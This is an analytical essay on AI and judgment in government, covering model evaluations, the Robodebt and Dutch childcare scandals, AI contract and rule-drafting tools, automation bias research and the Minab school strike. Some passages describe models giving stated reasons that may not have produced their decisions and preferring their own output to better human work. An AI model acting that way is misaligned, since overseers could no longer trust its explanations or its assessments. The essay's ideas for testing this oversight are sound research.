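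In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which its staff graded six recent models by hand on tasks from the group's own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on average than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

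His complaint is compatible with the results of TasteVal, which gave models a clear problem and, in the main test, a measure of success. People who ask for help at work often supply neither. An official who asks an agent to summarise a claimant's file may not think to mention telephone calls, and a summary that leaves out the clerk's advice can spoil an otherwise good decision. Models may soon get better at handling such requests, as they have at choosing experiments, where the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

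### Reasons and stakes

A model might decide as well as a judge, but not for the reasons it gives. Posner doubts that models' stated reasons produce their decisions, and counts this as an obstacle to AI judges. His doubt applies to people too, since the judges in the war crimes appeal experiment never mentioned the defendant's character. There is also no single human process for a model to match. Judges and students in the experiment differed in both how they moved through the documents and what they decided.

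Experiments can test whether a model's stated reason affected its decision. Researchers could take 200 files in which a model excused the claimant and gave as its reason that a clerk had misinformed her, delete the clerk's advice, and run each file again several times. If the model still excused 150 of the claimants, the advice was not necessary in those cases. Either another fact was sufficient or the stated reason was an afterthought, and deleting other facts one at a time would help to show which. This is easier to do with a model than with a judge, who would remember the file.

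Whether a model has anything at stake is harder to investigate. Its statements are little help, because its training text is full of people saying that they care. But Smith demands that a judge care about the difference between a record and the world, and an office could test the practical side of this demand. It could slip another woman's payroll record into a claimant's file and see whether an AI agent bothers to check it. The experts in TasteVal made a similar kind of check when they measured chance variation before trusting a result, which Fable 5.1 mostly didn't do.

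Even if a model always checked, Smith's followers could say that it did so only because its training rewarded checking. They would then have to explain what observation could change their minds. If none could, the dispute is about what caring is, and better experiments will not settle it.

Who answers for a decision depends partly on how people organise an office. An official who wrongly takes a family's rent money can lose her job, and she may feel ashamed even if nobody finds out. A company can withdraw a model that makes the same mistake, but nobody knows whether that would be a loss to the model. Posner said in his lecture that in a close case "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People can also argue with a model, and it may change its answer, but someone in the office would still have to defend the result.

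## What happened to judgment in automated government programmes

Experiments usually give a model a prepared file and record its answer. They leave out the office that would use the model, where somebody chooses the rules and a clerk or lawyer may notice that something is wrong. Several governments have automated decisions on a large scale, and inquiries, courts and journalists have since worked out who made those decisions before and after automation, and who saw the mistakes. In the two largest scandals, the software was far simpler than a language model.

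### Income averaging in Australia

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits reported to it with those their employers reported to the tax office. This turned up roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which staff could investigate about 20,000, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies. In each investigation, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to give details of its payments.

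Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, the discrepancy itself became grounds for a debt. The department asked people to explain it. If they did not reply, or could not document their answer, the department divided the income their employer had reported, often for a whole year, evenly among the fortnights and recalculated their benefits as if they had earned that average in every one. But Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight.

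Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, earning nothing. She earns 26,000 dollars that year, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight. Using invented rates, suppose the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 200 dollars in that fortnight.

| Dollars per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
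|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | 200 |
| Supposed overpayment | 0 | 400 |

She reported her earnings correctly and owes nothing, but the system calculates that she owes 400 dollars for each of 13 fortnights, or 5,200 dollars. If she never replies, the system can automatically add a 10% fee, which brings the debt to 5,720 dollars.

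The arithmetic is correct throughout. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the department) when it made the decision, and the 5,200 is also accurate by that standard. This is a clear case of reckoning in Smith's sense.

Glenn also rejected a criticism that the system had a 20% error rate. In about 20% of cases the department contacted someone and then raised no debt, a similar share to that under the old manual reviews. He was right that such an enquiry isn't necessarily an error. But the figure could not include false debts among people who never replied, because nobody had corrected their records.

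The Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) puts the government's unlawful claims at no less than 1.763 billion dollars against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly 4,070 dollars each. The government collected about 751 million dollars from some 381,000 of them, partly by taking their tax refunds and deducting money from their current benefits.

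In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains why so many people failed to disprove their debts. The reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Pilots had already shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online system had debts based on averaging.

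AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the online phase. One possible conclusion is that an official should have looked at each debt. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the report's message as a call for "a human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision.

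Before the online system opened, staff had spent a year applying the same method by hand, to 100,000 discrepancies by Glenn's count. Although people were doing the work, they relied on the tax office's figures when someone didn't reply, as the software later would. The older reviews had protected people because officials had to find out what an employer had actually paid.

### Who noticed, and what the department did about it

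The first doubts came from lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. The department consulted them in late 2014, and they questioned whether averaging was consistent with the law. An assistant director in the department that would run the scheme objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director shared these reservations but felt pressure to proceed, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

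In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, received advice in a memo that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was necessary and that officials would assess income the same way as before. The commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently reversed.

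After the department fully launched the online system in September 2016, it went from handling about 1,000 cases in a trial to sending 20,000 letters a week, and objections multiplied. By December, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably false debts, and the national council of welfare organisations had written to the minister explaining how averaging affected people with irregular earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he at first thought "they can't possibly have done that", and that he warned about averaging in 2017.

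Some people appealed their debts to a tribunal, where several members ruled that an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department did not appeal these rulings. It corrected the debt in each case and carried on averaging everyone else's income. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other claimants could not easily learn of them. In 2018 a law firm's draft advice also concluded that averaging was unlawful, but the department that had requested it never had it finalised. The scheme ended only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court, and after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt.

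The Ombudsman could have stopped it more than two years earlier. He investigated in 2017, but his report recommended better letters and more help for claimants and left averaging in place. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled him, and that an official at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. The Commission called both acts serious corrupt conduct but lacked the admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people, including Morrison.

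The government refunded what it had collected. In November 2020 it settled a class action for about 112 million dollars, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen, some of which suggested that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care whether it was. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to 548.5 million dollars, including 475 million in compensation. According to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 people will share this sum. Most can choose between a fixed payment of 1,000 or 1,750 dollars and an individual assessment, so the settlement can take account of differences between cases that the scheme ignored. The judge expects the last assessed claims to be paid by the end of July 2028.

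Of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), only two are mainly about automated decisions. Under those two, people would have a clear way to get such decisions reviewed, independent experts could inspect the rules and algorithms, and a body would audit the systems. Many of the others would make objections harder to ignore. For example, the budget process would require legal advice to accompany a proposal to Cabinet, the tribunal's successor would publish its important first-level decisions, and managers would have to consult frontline staff and respond to their feedback.

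### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software made only some of the choices that ruined families in the Dutch scandal, though popular accounts blame an algorithm. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in an article against the UAE's plan for AI agents, write that in 2021 a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud, and that parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros they never owed. The Dutch government did resign over the affair in January 2021, but most of the demands for repayment were years older.

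From 2013 the Dutch tax administration, which pays childcare benefits, used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. The model therefore unfairly influenced which families were scrutinised, but it did not determine how much they had to repay.

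That depended on how the tax administration read the law. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her whole share lost her entitlement for the entire year. Suppose a year's care costs 12,000 euros, the benefit covers 10,000, and a mother can prove payments of 11,500. Under this strict reading, she has to repay all 10,000 euros. If the benefit shrinks in proportion to what she can prove, she keeps 9,583 euros and repays 417. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict reading for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

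Officials made further choices that neither the model nor the strict reading required. In the best-known case, they suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of families who used it without first establishing what each family had done. They also attributed many parents' debts to intent or gross negligence, which disqualified those parents from ordinary repayment plans.

Here too, an insider noticed the problem. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, concluded in a memo that the administration had acted wrongly in the agency case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the same case. It became a national issue only through persistent work by the families' lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists. In December 2020 *Unprecedented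 Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry, blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration.

Unlike Robodebt's online phase, the Dutch process involved people at nearly every stage. Officials read the files, and judges heard the appeals. Most of them applied a harsh reading of the law that they could have questioned and that the judges could have changed.

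### An AI review of veterans' contracts

In February 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, part of the job went to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) with no experience in health care or government. ProPublica (2025) reports that by his second day he had written the first version of a tool that used a language model to label contracts "munchable" if the department could do without them.

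The tool's task comes closer to judgment than anything Robodebt's software did, because no rule settles which services a hospital system needs. But Lavingia gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, with instructions that did not explain how the department worked or which contracts the law required. The instructions exempted "direct patient care", which leaves out much of what doctors and nurses depend on. The model also misread prices, valuing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

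The tool flagged over 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of these, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all. Democratic staff of a Senate committee later counted 655, ProPublica reported. It is unknown how many of the cancelled contracts the department would have kept without the tool.

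People gave conflicting accounts of the human review. Lavingia said that he passed on a list, that VA staff corrected the wrong prices and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The department said that contracting experts and senior staff had reviewed each decision several times. But employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. One recalled having only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters, or about 40 words. The deadline and the character limit predate Lavingia's tool, so they show how the department was already treating objections, not how reviewers used the AI's list.

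Twenty people could have carefully reviewed the 2,000 flagged contracts in two and a half weeks, spending an hour on each. To save a contract, they would have needed the authority to keep it and to know what the hospital used it for. Outsiders could examine the tool's mistakes only because somebody gave ProPublica the code and the contracts it had flagged. Lavingia had published a version of the code, and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output.

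### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

In late 2025, the US Department of Transportation began planning to use Google's Gemini, a language model, to draft regulations. The department's rules cover matters such as aircraft and gas pipeline safety, and legal and policy experts usually draft them, often over months or years. ProPublica reported that a presenter at a December demonstration told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel later said that the department wanted "good enough" rules and that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He set a goal of 30 days from an idea to a draft ready for White House review.

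At the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed regulation, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself was missing. When asked about errors, the presenter said staff would deal with them. One employee took this to mean that their job would be "to proofread this machine product".

Proofreading is more likely to catch a wrong citation than a missing exception, because the proofreader has to know enough about the subject to think of the exception. Suppose a draft sets an inspection interval for pipelines but overlooks an older kind of weld that cracks sooner. The sentence reads well, so only someone who knows about the welds will object. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

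Outsiders can object too, when the department invites comments on a draft. But *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that agencies are also developing AI tools to sort those comments. An engineer's warning about welds might then be grouped with 500 general complaints about safety. Courts can still review the final rules, and former officials warn that courts may overturn those made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

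In January 2026, the only rule staff knew had been drafted this way was an unpublished aviation rule. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was as far ahead as it claimed. So there is no harm to trace yet, and Gemini may help experts who have time to check its work. The risk comes from combining faster drafting with fewer people who know the subject.

### Routine decisions in Finland

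Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, also makes decisions that no official checks individually. These decisions have caused no public scandal comparable to the Australian or Dutch ones, but that is weak evidence that they are correct, since people do not always notice a wrong decision. The way the agency chooses cases for automation is a better reason for confidence.

The Finnish agency Traficom says it follows the national statute by automating a decision only if nothing in the information or the grounds needs separate investigation. Otherwise an official decides. Before a system goes into use, the agency has to assess and document the system's legality, its rules and the quality of its information. Each automated decision has to include a notice that it was made by a machine.

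Finland's approach differs most clearly from Robodebt in how it treats doubt. In Finland, an unresolved question takes a case out of the automatic process, whereas Robodebt automatically created debts from discrepancies that nobody had explained. If the Australian department had followed the Finnish practice, officials would have had to look into every case in which someone failed to reply.

That would have cost money. With staff for about 20,000 investigations a year and 300,000 discrepancies, the department would not have pursued most of them, and some people would have kept benefits they were not entitled to. The government had counted on large savings from a process with as little human involvement as possible. Traficom's approach is easier for an agency whose decisions mostly depend on facts already in its registers, where few cases raise doubts.

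### Bad rules, automated judgments and ignored objections

Income averaging caused Robodebt's false debts, and automation mainly increased the number of victims. The woman in the example would have had the same false debt if officials had gone on averaging by hand, and no debt if the software had used her actual earnings for each fortnight, even with no official looking at her file. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, the department would have reached fewer than 90,000 people in the time it took to bill 433,000 under Robodebt.

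In the Dutch case, choosing applications at random would have ended the model's discriminatory selection. But a mother who could prove 11,500 of her 12,000 euros would still have had to repay 10,000 if her application was chosen. Most of the financial damage came from the strict reading of the law, which people adopted and judges upheld.

In both countries, then, a bad rule made by people did more harm than the automation of judgment. This supports the view that judgment moves to those who design a system, although ministers, lawyers and tribunal members still had opportunities to judge Robodebt while it was running.

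The veterans' contracts are the one case here in which officials plainly gave software a question that needed judgment. A current model that read whole contracts would probably make far fewer mistakes than that tool did. It would still need information from the hospitals about what they used each service for, because no contract fully explains this.

Removing a person who might object also did harm, but less simply than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. A compliance officer who telephoned the employer would have learned that the woman had not worked for half the year. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of software with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", so it could not make such a call. But the officers who averaged incomes by hand in 2015 did not prevent the false debts either. The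 lawyers who objected were never removed from the process, but their departments had no duty to stop when told that the scheme was unlawful.

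## Whether people who supervise a system still judge

Governments often respond to failures like these by having a system recommend and a person decide. This compromise avoids most legal limits on fully automated decisions, though less reliably since the SCHUFA ruling, and it seems to leave judgment with officials. But in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green adds that a human signature makes a faulty system easier to defend. Koulu (2020) similarly warns in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* that oversight could become "an empty procedural shell" that agencies use to justify automation.

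Researchers can test whether a supervising official still judges by giving her wrong advice, along with enough evidence to see that it is wrong.

### How people treat advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for it in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants read a prediction of how well some teachers would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

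In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that is often stereotyped negatively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it did not differ significantly between the algorithm's advice and the expert's. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show it, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness could fade as people forget the scandal.

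*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment with a mock system for predicting crime, in which Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers who behave like this can reject faulty advice, but they will also reject good advice that would correct their own mistakes.

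In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow the advice of either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. Improving the system therefore helped more than relying on people to catch its faults. The participants worked in personnel departments and banks, but a public office that awards grants or jobs makes similar decisions.

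Advice from a language model can mislead people who know the subject well. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with a model's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors whose recommendations contained no errors. The trial was small, but a difference this large would matter in any clinic or benefits office.

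The findings on doctors and Dutch civil servants are compatible because the studies tested different questions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer to a machine more than to an expert, while Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice makes decisions worse. People who trust software and colleagues equally can still make worse decisions when either gives them wrong advice.

### Why reviewers miss errors

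One reason is that reviewers often lack information of their own. An official who sees only a proposed demand for 350 and the payroll record behind it cannot tell that the payment was three months' wages. An experiment at West Point, the American military academy, suggests how much it helps to be able to do the task oneself. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

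In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education, including their training in AI, may explain the difference. But the cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds, before anyone received advice, they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%.

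The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct. The "tested" adviser was therefore no more accurate than the other, and the cadets were relying on its reputation, as officials often have to.

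*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the study of the child maltreatment hotline, cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on automated advice, and having to answer to others for a decision made them rely on it less. Accountability can have the opposite effect if managers ask officials for an explanation only when they disagree with the system. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights organisation, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The explanations included lack of time and fear of trouble with superiors. The low rate alone would not prove that clerks were deferring to the software, because they might have agreed with most of the results.

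Disagreeing can also mean more work. In a 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions. Some had to correct every error they reported, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report errors. In many offices, similarly, approving a proposal takes one click but rejecting it requires a written justification.

Finally, people are bad at finding rare errors, so a system can become harder to supervise as it improves. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more mistakes with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

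A little algebra shows when review is worthwhile. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the official corrects, and *w* the share of right ones that she mistakenly changes. Her review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the system's wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones. If the system gets 200 files in 1,000 wrong, she corrects 80 mistakes and adds 16, which is a large improvement. If it gets only 30 wrong, she corrects 12 and adds about 19, so the office would make fewer mistakes without her. Most of the bail judges who overruled a risk score also added more mistakes than they corrected. But this comparison counts all mistakes equally, and her review might still be worthwhile if the 12 she corrected would have made people lose their homes.

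### Designs that improve review

Some offices ask officials to record their own view before they see the system's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people. They also tested two other ways of slowing people down, making them wait for the advice and making them ask for it. Participants in these groups followed wrong advice less often than those who saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away, but they disliked the designs that helped most. Every participant in the West Point experiment answered before seeing any advice, so that experiment cannot show whether answering first helped.

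An official who records a view before seeing the system's advice may defend that view even against good advice. The Dutch police officers already favoured advice that confirmed their intuitions.

A system can also supply evidence without recommending anything. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina compared the two approaches in 2022, in experiments on choosing nutritious meals. People who received a recommendation and an explanation made better choices than people without help, but learned nothing about nutrition. The same happened when people made their own choice before seeing the recommendation. People who received only the explanation, and had to draw their own conclusion, made better choices and also learned about nutrition. For the benefits claimant's file, such a system might show that the employer's payment covers January to March and that the claimant rang the office on 4 February, and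 leave the official to work out what the claimant owes.

Offices could also deliberately show officials more errors. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A benefits office could similarly put known mistakes among its system's proposals, provided it removed them before any letter went out. It would then have an estimate of *c*, and could estimate *w* by comparing officials' other changes with a second, independent review.

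Designs that make people think use up some of the time the system was meant to save. An official who works out every case before seeing the system's proposal has done nearly all the old job. An office might therefore require this only for refusals, large debts and a random sample of other files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and the accountability of the user, so a design that works for X-rays may fail for benefit claims. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt it.

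### Maven and the school in Minab

Military commanders have less time for such precautions. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The United States had hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps people choose targets. The United States also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

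*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawn from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. The school stood on land that had belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, and American records still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff then entered the old classification into Maven along with other possible targets, and the school emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

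In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped staff do much of this work in minutes. Officials said some personnel relied too heavily on its AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. The Pentagon had also cut the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

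Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, some staff counted on Maven for a check that Palantir had never promised. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

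Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the strike at a school in Iran. According to Manson and Chang's *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, he thinks the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision" was obeyed, and that the strike shows why the principle is so important. The strike also shows how little the principle guarantees. People did make the final decision, and any of them could have found the school's website and social media accounts.

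Former military officials cited by Military Times blamed people and old data, not AI. This is compatible with the investigators' account, because the wrong classification was much older than Maven. But the software may have affected the chance that someone would question the classification. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

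Leaving more decisions to people would not reliably prevent such disasters either. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab by 26 November, so the public does not know what Claude did with the school's file, if anything, or how long anyone spent on it. It is also unclear whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised doubts about the site. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. A rule that merely required a person to approve each attack would not have prevented this one, which should concern the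 negotiators on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

Wood and Rebera want commanders to use a more demanding kind of judgment. They point out that a system may correctly identify someone as a lawful target but miss a moral reason not to attack. In Minab, the reviewers failed at the simpler task of finding out what the building was.

### Whether unused judgment fades

Even officials who supervise well today may lose that ability if they rarely decide a case themselves. The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the months before, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

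The fall of six percentage points is large enough to lead to deaths if the AI caused it. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and the clinics were doing many more examinations by then, so haste may explain part of the fall.

Research on pilots suggests that automation erodes thinking skills more than manual ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that they could still handle the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse.

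Newcomers, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils practice sessions in mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without chatbots. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm. A trainee in a benefits office who starts by approving an agent's proposals resembles the pupils with the ordinary chatbot.

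Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For*, argues more generally that even if AI carried out every specified task perfectly, people would still have to set its aims, give reasons for relying on it, challenge its results, refuse or change it, and take part in the practices it serves. Yao argues that the capacities to do these things last only if people have regular occasions to use them and institutions make their use count. Each successful delegation can remove one of those occasions, and nobody notices the loss until someone has to explain, repair or refuse what the system does. Yao calls this "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from ordinary loss of skill because it can happen while a few specialists remain as capable as ever.

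The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Yao defines the perfect AI as having no authority over aims, so the argument will not persuade someone who would give an AI that authority. But it correctly identifies a harm that accuracy figures leave out, which is the loss of people who can recognise a wrong decision. An office might need years to train such people, even if it could replace the decision itself within a week.

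The evidence from medicine and aviation applies best to officials who handle many similar cases and have to notice the unusual one. It applies less well to deciding what "reasonably" means. Officials do that by arguing with colleagues and courts, and they may keep the ability if those arguments continue. A government could test whether its officials are losing judgment by withholding the system's proposals from a random 5% of files each month and checking whether decisions on those files get worse.

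The evidence about doctors and pilots applies less directly to ministers and members of parliament. They have long left calculation to their staff, and opponents who want their jobs keep demanding reasons from them. A minister who uses AI to estimate the effects of a carbon tax still has to defend the tax in public. The risk of losing judgment grows if AI agents write both the minister's case and the opposition's reply, because neither side then has to work out what it thinks. Citizens also need some practice in judging public matters, but the measured losses in doctors' and pilots' skills give almost no indication of how much.

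### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of delegation reply that officials who no longer handle routine files can give hard cases more attention. A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with nearly 106,000 women supports them. Normally two radiologists read every image. For half of the women, AI sorted the images by risk, and most low-risk ones went to a single radiologist. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in that group and found 29% more cancers than in the other. But the clinics did not use the saved time to screen more women, and at least one radiologist still looked at every image.

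Other organisations have used the time saved to do more of the same work. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed the project that led to Maven, fears that ambitious officers will use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked, according to Manson and Chang. American forces had hit 13,000 targets in Iran by early April. Under Robodebt, Australia's benefits department likewise pursued far more people once automation had made each case cheaper.

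So the reply describes something managers can choose to do, but budget pressure often discourages it. When officials have fewer files to handle, a finance ministry may cut staff before anyone has spent an extra hour on a difficult claim.

Officials also learn from routine files. After reading hundreds of ordinary payroll records, an official can notice one that covers three months. If the system takes all the ordinary files, her successors will handle the strange ones without that experience. Their work would also be more tiring, since easy cases give people a rest between hard ones. Koulu cites the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's related argument that pauses and apparent inefficiencies in court procedure may give decision-makers the room they need to use discretion.
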